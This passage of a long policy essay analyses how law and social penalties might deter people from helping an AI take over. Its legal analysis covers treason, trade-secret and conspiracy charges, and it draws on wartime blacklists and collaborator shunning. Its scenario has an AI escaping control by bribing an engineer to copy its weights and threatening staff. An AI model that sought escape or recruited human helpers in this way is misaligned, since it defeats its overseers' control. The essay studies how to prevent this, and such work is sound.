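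The engineer still has to discount the threat. Suppose she thinks humans have a 50% chance of winning, and that if they win, there is a 30% chance they identify her and then a 50% chance they imprison her. About half of the Norwegians under investigation received some kind of sentence, though many of them avoided prison. Her chance of going to prison is then 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 7.5%, so a prison term worth −300 counts as −22.5. If she gives the AI a 90% chance of winning, her chance of prison falls to 1.5% and the term counts as −4.5.

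When she was sure that the winners would punish her if they caught her, her break-even odds were 50%. If she thinks there is only a 50% chance that they would, *F* falls from 100 to 55 and her break-even odds fall to 35%. But she should also doubt the AI's promise. If she gives it only a one in ten chance of paying her after it wins, *G* falls from 100 to 28 and her break-even odds rise to 66%. If reliable access logs also raised the chance of identifying her from 30% to 90%, she would help only if she thought the AI had more than about an 84% chance of winning.

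## Could treason law reach people who help an AI?

The engineer has reason to fear prison only if prosecutors could charge her with a crime. If she knowingly helps an AI overthrow her government, treason seems the obvious charge, but in the United States it would probably be the hardest to prove.

The US Constitution recognises only two kinds of treason: "levying war" against the country, and siding with its "enemies" by giving them "aid and comfort". A conviction requires either two witnesses to the same overt act (a deed, not just a plan) or a confession in open court. According to the National Constitution Center, the framers included the clause mainly to stop governments from using treason charges to silence political opponents. Warren explains in *What Is Giving Aid and Comfort to the Enemy?* that Congress can set the punishment but cannot change the definition. The punishment today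 is death or at least five years in prison.

### Is an AI an enemy?

American courts have mostly read "enemies" narrowly. An 1863 ruling that Warren quotes limits the word to subjects of "a foreign power in a state of open hostility" and excludes people rebelling against their own government. The war doesn't have to be declared. In *Treason*, an opinion from August 1798, Lee advised as US attorney general that France was an enemy because both countries had authorised a war at sea.

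Without a war, though, there is no enemy. Vladeck (2017) points out that even at the height of the Cold War, spying for the Soviet Union wasn't treason. He relies partly on *United States v. McWilliams* (1944), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in which the government accused thirty people of conspiring with Nazi officials. The court observed that treason of this kind requires aid to "enemies", and that Germany "did not become a statutory enemy until December 1941". Vladeck calls the case a treason prosecution, but the charge was conspiracy to cause insubordination in the armed forces, under a June 1940 law. The court's remark about treason was therefore an aside, though it states the usual rule clearly.

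An American company's AI is not a foreign power, and nobody is at war with it when the engineer copies its weights. The government might later decide to treat it as an enemy. Larson (2017), a law professor, argues that a cyberattack creates a state of war only if the attacked country chooses to treat it as one. But under the reasoning in *McWilliams*, a decision made in December would not turn help given in November into treason. This form of treason could therefore cover people who joined the AI after open fighting began, but not those whose early help made the fighting possible.

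Treason law would apply more easily if a foreign state at war with the United States were running the AI. Civil War law offers another basis for applying it. Warren writes that rebels may become enemies once they form an "organized body politic". In *The Law of Treason*, a judge instructing a grand jury about the seizure of federal forts went further and counted everyone who adhered to the rebels as an enemy. An AI that held territory and ran its own institutions might count as an enemy on either reading, but by then humans could be close to losing, and a threat to punish its helpers after the war would do little to deter them.

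### Is helping an AI levying war?

Treason by levying war requires force, and traditionally a group of people to use it, but it doesn't require a foreign state. Simpson's *Treason and Terror* (2018) notes that the first treason cases under the Constitution concerned Americans who used arms to resist federal authority. In 1807 Chief Justice John Marshall presided over the trial of Aaron Burr, a former vice-president accused of plotting to seize New Orleans. Marshall ruled that to levy war "troops must be embodied, men must be assembled". Justia's *Levying War* describes his rulings as confining the offence to the actual waging of war.

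Larson sees two ways to apply the assembly requirement today. A court could still insist on an assembly of people, or it could decide that the requirement only reflected conditions in 1807, when one person could do little to wage war alone. He thinks the first reading leads to odd results, since flying a plane into the Pentagon would be levying war with two terrorists in the cockpit but not with one. Nobody knows whether a court would count ten thousand copies of an AI as an assembly of men.

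Whether an act is treason also depends on its target. Larson would readily call it treason to hack into the Pentagon and launch a missile at Washington, or to disable the national power grid. He compares hacking a retailer and destroying its data to burning down its headquarters, which is a serious crime but not treason. He likens stealing documents to burglary, and as far as he knows, nobody thought the Watergate burglars were traitors. The engineer copies a private company's files, which on this analogy is burglary, not treason.

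Later events could change that. Marshall also held that once people have assembled to wage war, everyone in the conspiracy who plays a part, "however minute, or however remote from the scene of action", is a traitor. If the AI and a group of human helpers attacked the government, and the engineer had been in league with them from the start, prosecutors could argue that copying the weights was her part in the war. If the AI attacked using only machines, prosecutors would first have to persuade a court to drop the requirement that people assemble.

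### Allegiance, intent and fear

Only someone who owes allegiance to the United States can commit treason against it. Goodell (2016) explains in *The Revival of Treason* that citizens owe allegiance wherever they are, while foreigners owe it only while they are in the country. The Supreme Court applied the rule for citizens to Tomoya Kawakita, an American-born dual citizen who abused American prisoners of war while working as an interpreter in Japan. A French engineer could therefore commit treason against the United States while working in San Francisco, but not by doing the same thing from her company's Paris office.

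Wanting only money is no defence to treason. Warren quotes a Supreme Court case about a man who traded with the Confederacy and said he had only wanted to make money. The court replied that someone who sells a weapon to a lunatic, knowing that the lunatic will kill himself with it, could offer the same excuse. It would also fail for an engineer who helped an AI only for her billion dollars.

An engineer who acted out of concern for the AI's welfare has a somewhat better argument, because treason requires an intent to betray. But Warren writes that courts treat people as intending the natural consequences of their actions. If she knew that the AI meant to overthrow the government, her sympathy for it probably wouldn't excuse her. A colleague who believed he was copying the weights for a safety evaluation would have no intent to betray.

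Courts have been strict about when fear excuses treason. Under an 1861 ruling that Warren cites, only the fear of death can excuse joining the enemy. An employee might have an argument if an AI threatened to kill his daughter, but he would have none if it threatened to publish his private messages.

### Two witnesses to a keystroke

In June 1942 Anthony Cramer met two German saboteurs in New York. Witnesses saw them drinking together but could not say what they discussed or whether Cramer helped them. In 1945 the U.S. Supreme Court overturned his treason conviction. It held that the overt act must show that the accused actually gave the enemy aid, and that two witnesses must testify to every act from which the jury infers this.

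The engineer copies the weights alone at a keyboard. Larson thinks prosecutors could almost never produce two witnesses in such cases, and notes that even a perfectly clear video of the crime would not be enough by itself. The access logs that make her easy to identify would not be enough by themselves either. Unless two people watched her do it, perhaps as part of an undercover operation, prosecutors would need her to confess in court.

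The legal historian Willard Hurst objected to requiring actual aid for treason. In a passage Goodell quotes, he warned that if the law waits until the enemy has received help, the treason may succeed so completely that "there will no longer be a sovereign to punish it". His objection is stronger for an AI than for Cramer's saboteurs, because one completed upload might be all the help the AI needs. An engineer whose upload failed halfway would not meet the requirement, because the AI would have received no aid.

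Prosecutors could still win treason convictions after Cramer's case. Goodell reports that about a dozen treason prosecutions went to trial in the following decade, and all but one ended in convictions that higher courts upheld. Several of the defendants had broadcast propaganda for enemy governments, whereas people who help an AI would presumably be more discreet.

### Building a dangerous AI and helping one attack

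Some AI companies openly aim to build systems powerful enough to reshape the world, which might include overthrowing a government. US courts arguably would not convict them of treason or sedition for this. The Constitution protects talk about dangerous technology unless the speaker means to provoke imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. The standard of proof for treason is exceptionally high. Sedition charges usually require an agreement to use force, and courts won't infer one from a chain of guesses about what a future AI might do.

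This argument is persuasive for a company that builds a risky product and hopes to control it, since such a company hasn't agreed to attack anyone. It is much less persuasive for the engineer. The AI has told her what it wants, she has accepted its offer, and she has acted as well as talked. Prosecutors would still face the problems of enemies, force and witnesses, but if a record of the conversation survived, they wouldn't have to guess what she intended.

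The same reasoning applies to executives. If a chief executive learned that a model was trying to seize control and ordered staff to fulfill its requests, he could not use the argument about companies that build risky products as a defense.

### What could prosecutors charge instead?

American prosecutors have largely stopped bringing treason charges. Since the early 1950s they have brought only one treason indictment, in 2006, against Adam Gadahn, a Californian who appeared in al-Qaeda videos. He was never tried, and an American drone strike killed him in 2015. In roughly the two decades after the September 2001 attacks, the Justice Department brought nearly 1,000 terrorism cases. These charges can carry comparably long sentences, don't need two witnesses, and often require only that the accused knew whom they were supporting, not that they intended to betray anyone.

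According to Justia's *Doubtful State of the Law of Treason Today*, this practice of charging treasonable acts under other names has avoided many of the difficulties that Marshall's rulings created. Marshall himself had recommended it, because he thought the legislature should decide how to punish crimes that did not clearly fit the constitutional definition of treason.

Several federal offences might cover some of what the engineer does.

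| Offence | Maximum prison term | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Computer fraud | 5 years for a first offence committed for gain | May not cover an employee with permission to open the files |
| Theft of trade secrets | 10 years | Requires intent to benefit someone economically |
| Support for a foreign terrorist organisation | 20 years, or life if someone dies | The government must first have designated a foreign organisation |
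| Support for listed terrorist crimes | 15 years, or life if someone dies | The helper must know or intend that her help is for one of those crimes |
| Seditious conspiracy | 20 years | Requires at least two people and a plan to use force |
| Assisting a rebellion | 10 years | Nobody knows whether an AI can rebel |

An engineer whose job includes opening the model's weights could argue that opening them for a forbidden purpose is not computer fraud, which otherwise looks like the natural charge. The Supreme Court narrowed that offence in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden.

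Theft of trade secrets fits the copying better. The law covers taking a secret for the economic benefit of anyone other than its owner, so it fits an engineer who is acting for money. A colleague who freed the model because he thought it was suffering might not intend any economic benefit, and someone who ignored an alarm would not have taken anything.

A conspiracy charge would be difficult if the engineer's only partner was the AI. Seditious conspiracy needs "two or more persons", and the general definition of a person in federal law includes companies and associations but doesn't mention AI systems. Federal courts already hold that someone who agrees only with an undercover agent has not conspired with anyone, because the agent never meant to commit the crime. They might treat an agreement with software similarly. One engineer working with ten thousand copies of the AI might therefore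 not be a conspirator, but two engineers who planned the upload together could be, if they also planned or supported the use of force.

A similar doubt affects any charge of helping the AI commit a crime, since something that isn't a person may not be able to commit one. Federal law partly resolves this, because anyone who wilfully causes an act that would have been a crime if she had done it herself is guilty of that crime. Prosecutors could argue that the AI was the helper's instrument. Her lawyers would reply that she didn't control it or choose its targets.

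Most helpers would probably be guilty of some crime, but their lawyers would have plenty to argue about. The most likely charge, theft of trade secrets, addresses the harm to one company's business rather than the attempt to overthrow humanity. If the engineer discounts future years in prison at 10% a year, a new offence with a sentence five times as long would increase the threat by only about 60%. If the new offence's clearer wording also raised her chance of conviction after being caught from 50% to 90%, that alone would increase the threat by 80%.

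### The king in possession

A treason law protects whoever can enforce it. Henry VII took the English crown by defeating Richard III on 22 August 1485, and his first parliament dated his reign from the day before. This made the men who had fought for Richard traitors to Henry, even though Richard was the crowned king when they fought.

Ten years later Henry had reason to worry about this precedent. A pretender, Perkin Warbeck, had tried to land in Kent in July 1495, and anyone asked to fight for Henry might have wondered what a victorious Warbeck would do to him. The Treason Act of that year provided that nobody who served "the king for the time being" in his wars could later be punished for it as a traitor. In the engineer's formula, Henry was trying to reduce *A*, the punishment a victorious challenger would impose on loyalists.

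The plan was weak because it depended on the challenger honouring it, as Sir Henry Vane found after the English Civil War. Vane had served the republic that governed England after the execution of Charles I in 1649. When Charles II returned in 1660 and put him on trial, Vane argued that he had obeyed the government actually in power. The judges answered that Charles II had been king even while he was in exile. They convicted Vane, and he was executed in 1662. An AI that had defeated humanity would have even less reason to respect a human law that protected loyalists.

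In southern Ukraine, too, courts on both sides are punishing residents for disloyalty. The Insider's *At least 555 Ukrainians have faced treason and espionage charges from Russia* (2026) includes the case of Snizhana Yakunina, a resident of Enerhodar in the Zaporizhzhia region, whom a Russian occupation court sentenced to 14 years for treason. In October 2026, Regionews.UA's *Колаборанта з Запоріжжя засудили до 12 років ув’язнення* reported that a Ukrainian court had sentenced a man from the same region to 12 years, and confiscated his property, for working in the occupation police. Under Russian law only a citizen can commit treason, so the court that convicted Yakunina treated her as owing loyalty to the state that had invaded her town.

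### A collaboration law written in wartime

Ukraine already had a treason law when Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, but it was a blunt tool for dealing with everyone who might work with an occupier. On 3 March its parliament created a separate offence of collaboration, which came into force on 15 March. The penalties depend on what the collaborator did:

- Publicly denying Russia's aggression, or calling for support of it, brings a ban of 10 to 15 years from certain posts or activities.
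- Giving material resources to armed groups working for Russia, or doing business with the occupiers, can bring three to five years in prison.
- Voluntarily taking a senior post in an occupation administration brings five to ten years.
- Serving in the occupation's police, courts or armed groups brings 12 to 15 years.
- If the more serious kinds of collaboration cause deaths, the sentence is 15 years or life.

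A graded offence of this kind lets prosecutors charge a minor official without accusing him of treason. They can also charge it alongside treason. Korrespondent.net's *Служили врагу* reports that ten residents of Donetsk, Luhansk and Crimea who had volunteered to fight for Russia were convicted on both charges.

Ukrainian prosecutors have opened thousands of collaboration cases. Many of the accused live in Russia or in areas it occupies, so the courts often try them in absentia. A court can then convict someone the police can't reach and confiscate any property he left behind. But a defendant on the other side of the front may never learn of the trial, and can't easily instruct a lawyer even if he does. An AI company could have similar difficulties with an employee who fled abroad, though if the logs survived, the evidence against him might be easier to check than a witness's account of life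 under occupation.

The UN human rights office and Human Rights Watch have criticised the offence as too broad and too vague. One of their main concerns is that it can punish people who kept basic services running for their neighbours. International law allows an occupier to require civilians to do some of this work, such as maintaining public utilities, so a Ukrainian could face prosecution for work the occupier lawfully made her do. The word "voluntarily" in the law should protect her, but it's hard to tell who volunteered under occupation.

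The same problem would arise if an AI took over a region's power grid and hospitals. A nurse who followed its instructions and a technician who kept the electricity on would both be cooperating with it, though neither would have helped it take control. Henry VII's law was wiser on this point than the legal arguments that condemned Vane, because it distinguished people who help a ruler seize power from those who obey one already in power.

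### Why the law has to come first

Ukraine's collaboration offence took effect 19 days after the invasion. A person who helped the invaders during those 19 days and then stopped had not committed that offence, though treason or another existing offence might still apply. The Afghan government's public collapse took nine days, less than half as long as that gap.

Legislators couldn't fix this afterwards. The US Constitution bans retroactive criminal laws, including laws that increase the punishment for an earlier crime. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has a similar ban, which governments may not suspend even in an emergency. The covenant makes an exception, which reflects the trials of Nazi leaders after the Second World War, for acts that were already criminal under general principles of law recognised by the community of nations. A prosecutor might try to use this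 exception against someone who had helped an AI kill millions of people, but it would do little to help convict someone for an upload that investigators stopped on the first night.

*McWilliams* shows how a law can apply to a conspiracy that began before the law passed. The defendants had allegedly joined a Nazi movement that began in 1933, but Congress did not make their alleged conduct a crime until June 1940. They objected that the indictment mentioned earlier events. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia allowed prosecutors to use those events as evidence of what the defendants later intended, but the crime itself had to be a conspiracy that continued after the law passed. That requirement could be met for people accused of spreading propaganda for years, but it might not be met for the engineer, whose upload might be over in an hour, before a new law passed.

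After its liberation, Norway tried collaborators under a law that also covered people who had left the fascist party before the exiled government issued its first treason decree, but the courts rarely punished those who had left early. Even if judges apply a law retroactively, it cannot deter anyone who acted before it existed. Creating a new offence during a crisis might also lead the engineer to think that the government was losing and that the AI was more likely to win.

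### What a new offence would have to define

A new law could avoid the problems of "enemies" and "levying war" by leaving out both terms. It would have to define the AI behaviour it covers, and it shouldn't require prosecutors to prove that a takeover was under way, since it aims to convict people before one succeeds. A workable test might be whether the AI was trying to escape the control of the people legally responsible for it, or to gain power over weapons, infrastructure or a government without lawful authority.

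The offence would also have to list the forms of help. Copying weights to an unauthorised server, disabling monitoring, handing over passwords and moving money for the AI are specific enough for an employee to recognise. Covering attempts would deal with Hurst's objection, because an upload that failed halfway would still be a crime. The offence should not depend on an agreement between two people or on the AI having committed a crime, so that a single helper could be guilty. If it applied to anyone working on a system developed in the country, wherever they lived, prosecutors wouldn't have to prove allegiance, although other governments might refuse to extradite their citizens.

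Knowledge is the most important element of the offence. The prosecution should have to prove that the defendant helped the AI while knowing or believing that it was trying to take over. This would exclude an employee who thought he was running an evaluation. A separate and much milder offence could cover people who ignored obvious warnings, but if it were too harsh, employees who had made an honest mistake would have a reason to hide it.

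US courts would ask whether such an offence was treason under another name. The Supreme Court said in Cramer v. United States that Congress couldn't avoid the two-witness rule by renaming the same crime. Courts have since rejected this argument against espionage and seditious conspiracy charges, because those offences have different elements. An offence that applied to foreigners, didn't require betrayal and concerned AI systems would probably survive the same challenge.

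A careless law would be most likely to catch safety researchers. They deliberately train models to misbehave, remove their safeguards and test whether they will try to escape, so a list of forbidden acts could include their ordinary work. An exemption for anything an employer approves would protect them, but it would also protect a chief executive who sided with the AI and approved his own crime. A better exemption might cover tests that researchers record beforehand and run in a contained environment, with someone outside the project able to inspect the record. It should protect a researcher whose containment fails, as long as she doesn't then help the model escape.

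People who argue for AI welfare also need protection for their speech. Ukraine punishes some collaborators for what they say. In 2010 the US Supreme Court upheld the ban on supporting foreign terrorist organisations even when the support was teaching Kurdish and Tamil groups to pursue their aims peacefully, because the teachers would be coordinating with the groups. If legislators copied the ban's wording to cover AIs, a campaigner who drafted a petition for an AI's rights with its help might be guilty of supporting the AI.

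The *McWilliams* trial is a warning about prosecuting opinions. According to Time's *U.S. At War*, the defendants were likely to argue that they had only exercised free speech, for example by saying that communists controlled the government. Many of their views were repellent. The trial produced no verdict because the judge died in November 1944 and another judge later dismissed the charges. A law aimed at people who help an AI should therefore exclude speeches, lawsuits, research and lobbying, including arguments that AI ought to replace humanity. An advocate could then say in public that a model deserves its freedom, and would commit the offence only if she knowingly helped it break out.

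## Which penalties can be imposed before anyone knows who will win?

Even a well-drafted criminal law deters the engineer mainly through the prospect of a trial, which could be a year away, and human courts may no longer exist by then. But within a week, her employer could dismiss her, her bank could freeze her account, and her colleagues could stop speaking to her. These penalties don't have to be as harsh as prison, because an immediate penalty as large as what she stands to gain deters her even if she is certain that the AI will win.

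Such a penalty can work only if someone catches the helper in time and the AI can't compensate her for it later. Governments and resistance movements faced both problems in the Second World War, when they penalised companies and collaborators years before the outcome was clear.

### The Allied blacklists

On 17 July 1941, almost five months before the United States entered the war, Roosevelt (1941) created the Proclaimed List of Certain Blocked Nationals in *Proclamation 2497*. He told officials to list anyone they deemed to be acting, directly or indirectly, for the benefit of Germany or Italy. While a person or firm was on the list, US authorities treated them as German or Italian, whatever their real nationality, froze their property in the United States, and blocked exports to them of arms, machinery and other controlled goods.

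The first list named some 1,800 firms and individuals in Latin America. *Time* called it "total economic war". Britain already had its own blacklist, the Statutory List, and the minister in charge told Parliament that the two lists were rapidly becoming identical (Hansard, *Economic Warfare Black List*).

Listing could ruin a business within weeks. Colombia's foreign minister called the list "economic excommunication". In *Todos son peligrosos*, a study of the Germans of Ecuador, Friedman (2004) writes that many firms there went bankrupt immediately because they could no longer trade with the United States.

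The threat also reached firms that had no connection with Germany except their customers. Friedman says that anyone who did business with a listed firm went on the list too. The official policy in 1943 was narrower, according to the State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Uruguay (Dawson)*. Officials were to list a firm for such dealings only in these cases:

- It had passed on materials that came from the United States.
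- Its dealings with listed firms were consistent, deliberate and substantial.
- The transaction was of particular help to the listed firm in its undesirable activities.

Otherwise, embassies were to accept a written undertaking from the firm if they thought it would keep its word. The US embassy in Uruguay had asked about listing firms for a fixed period as a penalty. The committee in Washington refused because it regarded the list as a weapon of economic warfare, not a way of "meting out punishment". A firm could therefore hope to get off the list if it stopped helping Germany, an incentive that a fixed penalty would not have given it.

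### Losing trade now and losing it after the war

A firm on an Allied wartime blacklist lost its trade regardless of who eventually won. By 1943 this penalty was becoming a weaker deterrent, because the war might soon end and the lists might end with it. Allied officials also began to consider a deferred penalty.

Winant (1943) described the plan in a telegram sent from London that September, *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Winant) to the Secretary of State*. Diplomats would approach selected firms in Switzerland, Sweden, Spain and Portugal and suggest orally that the blacklists might outlast the war. Newspaper articles would remind readers that blacklists had outlasted the previous war. The officials wanted to avoid a public commitment, partly because they hadn't decided whether post-war listing was a good idea. If they had to issue a statement, it would say that the Allies did not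 intend to keep the lists permanently, but that removal might take longer for European firms that had equipped the German military.

Suppose a Swedish firm can earn 100 from German orders during the rest of the war. If the Allies list it, it will lose 80 in other trade before the war ends, and another 50 afterwards if they win and keep it on the list. The wartime loss alone wouldn't deter it. If the firm believes the Allies' warning and thinks they have a 90% chance of winning, its expected loss is 125, so it turns the orders down. If it thinks they have a 30% chance, its expected loss is only 95, so it accepts them. The warning was therefore much better suited to the autumn of 1943, when Germany was retreating, than it would have been to 1941.

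On 26 September 1944 the British and American governments made the threat public. Hansard (1944) records Lord Selborne, the British minister, telling the House of Lords that the Statutory List would continue for a time after Germany's defeat, and that some neutrals who had "gone out of their way to assist Germany" would stay on it. He also gave practical reasons, saying the Allies needed to control German businesses abroad, find people who were hiding German property or looted goods, and continue the war against Japan. The State Department spoke more openly of punishment in its announcement, including for firms that had collaborated for quick profits, according to *Post-War Control* (1944), a story in the New Zealand newspaper the Dominion.

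The practical reasons made the threat more believable. Imprisoning a defeated traitor does little for the winners, but the lists would still be useful to them. In July 1945, for example, Swiss diplomats wanted the United States to remove Scintilla, a company with a majority German interest, from its list. Grew (1945) reported that US officials refused to do so until they controlled the German interest, and that the Swiss might help them get it.

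The Allies kept their word, but not for long. The Otago Daily Times' *Restriction Lifted* (1946) reports that the United States withdrew its list on 8 July 1946, 14 months after Germany surrendered, while Britain was abolishing its own list of 5,800 merchants in neutral countries. The State Department warned that this did not mean the firms had been cleared.

### Did firms change their behaviour?

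Some firms clearly changed their conduct after being blacklisted. When US officials updated the list in September 1941, they added 300 names and removed 65, and The Pittsburgh Press' *300 Firms Put on Blacklist* (1941) reports that some of the 65 had taken satisfactory corrective action. By April 1943, the great majority of removals had followed changes the firms had made, according to a memorandum in the State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Argentina (Armour)*. But the memorandum gave no figures, and it was defending the list to a government that objected to it. We also can't infer much from the firms that were removed about those that stayed on the list.

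Undertakings are slightly better evidence, because they show firms responding before they were listed. In November 1943 a British minister told the House of Commons that a large number of neutral firms had signed one, according to Hansard (1943). The signatures show that these firms wanted to avoid listing, but not that they kept their promises. The Swiss engineering company Sulzer Brothers refused to sign. Its deliveries of marine diesel engines to the Axis had risen sharply that summer, and British officials asked it to return to its normal pre-war volume of trade. When it wouldn't, they put it on the Statutory List, which by then contained 1,164 Swiss names.

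Diplomats thought the warnings about the post-war period worked too. Notes to a telegram that Winant sent in October 1943 record two reports from the following January. The US legation in Stockholm felt "reasonably certain" that a warning would be enough to keep Swedish firms out of undesirable deals, and the embassy in Madrid called the campaign a "welcome and useful weapon". But these diplomats were issuing the warnings themselves, and Germany's defeats would have made neutral firms more cautious anyway.

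*Escaping "Safehaven"* (Andersen 2008) uses the board minutes of Christiani & Nielsen, a Danish construction company with branches in Europe and the Americas. In November 1940, its managers in Copenhagen, under German occupation, agreed to take on military projects for Germany outside Denmark. The company later built submarine bunkers in French ports. In February 1942, two months after the United States entered the war, the managers decided that the risk to their overseas branches had fallen. They reasoned that the Allies would be more forgiving of a company based in occupied territory than of one in neutral Sweden. Andersen thinks their success in the German market had distorted their judgement.

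The New York office instead signed an undertaking in 1940 not to send money to enemy territory or correspond with Copenhagen. Nearly all the Latin American managers followed its lead and broke with head office. The exception was Harald Broe in Brazil, who openly supported Germany even after US diplomats warned him in 1942 that they might blacklist the company. They blacklisted him in March 1944. His branch, the company's most profitable in the Americas, could no longer buy building materials and had to suspend its projects. It nearly collapsed before the Allies let it continue under New York's management.

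The penalty therefore had the most influence on managers whose business depended on the Allies. The managers in Copenhagen kept building in the French ports until the summer of 1944. Broe was as exposed to the penalty as his colleagues in the Americas, but his sympathies seem to have mattered more to him. This is a single company, and its New York managers may have preferred the Allies anyway. But sympathy is a less likely explanation for the decisions of the economist Bertil Ohlin, who chaired the Swedish branch. He first refused a British demand to stop sending money to Copenhagen, then agreed to cut the payments substantially once the branch itself was at risk.

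### When innocent people are on the list

The US government told Argentina that no name went on or came off the list unless all six agencies agreed. This rule probably prevented some hasty listings, but it also let any one of the six block a correction. Friedman found that in Ecuador it could take more than a year just to learn that Washington had not yet decided, and by then a firm might be bankrupt.

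He also describes criteria so loose that having relatives in Germany, or children at the German School, could be enough to get someone listed. About half of the 6,000 Germans in Ecuador were Jewish refugees, and only seventy belonged to the Nazi party. Some of the refugees were listed, despite their protests, because officials suspected them of associating with Nazis. Ecuador's only shoelace manufacturer was also listed, though its staff were all Ecuadorian and the only material it imported was metal tips from the United States.

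Mistakes like these hurt innocent people and also weaken deterrence. Suppose listing costs a merchant 100, and officials list 60% of those who help Germany and 10% of those who don't. Helping then raises his expected loss by 50, from 10 to 60. If officials instead list 40% of those who don't help, helping raises his expected loss by only 20, even though they still list 60% of those who do. A man listed for having a brother in Hamburg can't change that, so the threat gives him no reason to behave differently.

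Some people also had a motive to accuse others falsely. According to the Colombian magazine Semana, corrupt officials and envious neighbours in Latin America sometimes denounced prosperous immigrants, hoping to get their businesses and homes. Governments could gain from the list too. *The Ambassador in Ecuador (Scotten) to the Secretary of State* (1944) describes a decree under which Ecuador used listed people's blocked money as capital for its development banks and gave them bonds in return, payable over 20 years. Some people's money would stay blocked even after their names came off the list. The embassy also wanted to postpone removing certain notorious names because it feared that removing them would damage the list's prestige.

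### Courts without prisons

The Allies could impose these penalties because they controlled the trade that firms wanted. The Polish resistance controlled no territory, but it also punished collaborators while Germany still occupied the country. In April 1940 the Polish government in exile authorised secret courts to try traitors and informers. The courts had no prisons, so they relied on penalties such as fines, beatings and death. They could also sentence a collaborator to infamy, which meant that the underground press published his name and loyal Poles had a duty to shun him.

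Historians estimate that the courts handled between 10,000 and 17,000 cases of collaboration and passed more than 3,500 death sentences, of which the resistance carried out about 2,500. The courts left some cases for review after the war, but many collaborators were punished long before anyone had won.

It is hard to say how many people this deterred. An estimated 3,000 to 4,000 people in Warsaw blackmailed or denounced Jews in hiding, and about 30% of the people executed there had done this. Even if all 2,500 executions had taken place in Warsaw, that would be about 750 people, or at most a quarter of the blackmailers and denouncers. The share executed must have been lower, though some of the others may have received lesser sentences.

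The Germans could also retaliate. In March 1941 resistance fighters shot Igo Sym, a well-known actor who worked with the occupiers, at his flat in Warsaw. The Germans executed 21 hostages in revenge. Secret courts also often judged people in their absence and had no good way to correct a mistake, and executions were irreversible. Governments whose ordinary courts still work have no excuse for using secret ones.

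The Polish case shows that a side that loses control of a country can still penalise people in it, at least for a time. But the resistance depended on the Germans failing to discover its couriers, printing presses and meetings. An AI that could read most messages and watch through most cameras would be much harder to hide from. Humans would probably have to impose most immediate penalties early, while their institutions still worked.

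### Why shame doesn't wait for victory

Shunning someone takes no court and very little organisation. In occupied Norway, people refused to sit next to members of the fascist party on trams, and the authorities eventually made it an offence to stand while seats were free. From the autumn of 1940, athletes boycotted competitions run by the new regime's sports authority, and spectators stayed away. Germany dominated most of western Europe at the time, so anyone waiting to see who would win would have had little reason to join in. A party member lost his friends at once, and would not have got them back simply because Germany won.

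The boycott worked because so many people held the same view of the party and knew that others did too. In February 1942 the government of Vidkun Quisling, the party's leader, ordered all teachers to join a new union. Most sent letters of refusal with nearly identical wording, so each knew that the others were refusing too. Police arrested about 1,100 teachers, but anyone who did join would have had to face colleagues who had refused.

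It is less clear whether the boycott kept people out of the party. Shame could help explain why the party's growth slowed, but so could a shortage of willing recruits. The boycott probably had less effect on existing members, because they had one another for company, and those who had already lost their old friends had little more to lose from their disapproval.

US officials also tried to use shame. In *The Secretary of State to Diplomatic Representatives in the American Republics*, Acheson asked embassies to propose clubs, schools and chambers of commerce for the Proclaimed List, although these did no trade that the list could stop. He expected the stigma to make members resign if they had joined for business or social reasons and were not strongly pro-Axis. He evidently did not expect it to sway committed Nazis.

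Whether shame deters a potential helper depends on how many of her colleagues disapprove and how likely they are to find out. Suppose the engineer would suffer a loss of 120 if all her colleagues despised her for helping an AI and would gain 120 if they all admired her, and that her feelings depend on the balance between the two groups. If the AI has a 90% chance of winning and both deferred stakes are 100, deterring her takes an immediate penalty of 80. Shame alone provides that only if at least five in six of her colleagues disapprove and she is sure that they will find out. If they are evenly split, shame has no effect, and if most of them admire her, their opinion becomes a reward. If there is only a 50% chance that they will find out, shame alone can't deter her even if they all disapprove.

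The general public's views matter less to a potential helper than those of the few people whose respect she wants. If her closest friends think that AI should succeed humanity, a newspaper exposé might make her a hero to them. She may also come to value the AI's approval if she talks to it for several hours a day and it tells her that future generations will thank her.

Shame may also depend partly on who people expect to win. Colleagues who would have shunned an employee for helping the AI may become more polite if they think it will soon be in charge and will favour her. Norwegians kept up their boycott even when Germany looked strongest, but many of them had a country, a king and a government in exile to be loyal to. AI companies have no equivalent tradition, and a norm that staff discuss only after the first betrayal will probably come too late.

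### Naming people in public

A helper has little to fear from her neighbours if nobody can identify her. The US broadcasts to Hungary in 1944 rarely named perpetrators, which may be one reason they achieved so little. By contrast, *Life* magazine published a list in August 1942 of French people whom the resistance had condemned as collaborators, and said that some would be assassinated and others tried once France was free.

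One of them was the singer Maurice Chevalier. He had performed at a German camp for French prisoners of war, and said he had done so in return for the release of ten prisoners. The French authorities cleared him after the liberation, but resistance fighters could have killed him before then if they had acted on the list.

The list's effect on collaborators is unknown. *Life* sold most of its copies to Americans, who couldn't shun a collaborator in Paris. The shame would be immediate only if the news reached people the collaborator met every day, as it did when Poland's underground press printed the names of people sentenced to infamy. Otherwise the list was mainly a threat of what might happen later.

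If an AI company finds that an engineer has helped an AI try to take over, it would usually do better to tell her colleagues than to tell the world. She is likely to care about their opinion, and they need to know not to share passwords with her. The company could tell them after a quick hearing, and correct the record with them if it turned out to be wrong. Publishing her name worldwide would make it much harder to clear, and might also push her towards the AI, as the only side still willing to have her.

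### Could the AI make up the loss?

Employers and governments can impose penalties today, but much of the harm from those penalties comes later. Suppose dismissal would do the engineer 80 units of harm, 20 from distress over the next few weeks and 60 from losing her career. If a victorious AI would compensate her for the career, or if nobody will have a career after it wins, she suffers the 60 only if humans win. With a 90% chance of an AI victory, the expected harm from losing her career is 6, so dismissal deters her by 26 instead of 80.

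Similarly, a victorious Germany might have offered the Swedish firm that gave up Allied trade enough new business to make up for the loss. A penalty keeps its full force if a person suffers it before the outcome, like a month without money, or can't recover from it afterwards, like a friend never speaking to them again.

The length of the contest matters just as much. If investigators have a 10% chance each day of discovering what she did, they have a 27% chance of catching her within three days and a 96% chance within thirty. A penalty of 300 then has an expected value of 81 in a three-day contest and 287 in a thirty-day one.

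### Shutting a helper out of AI work

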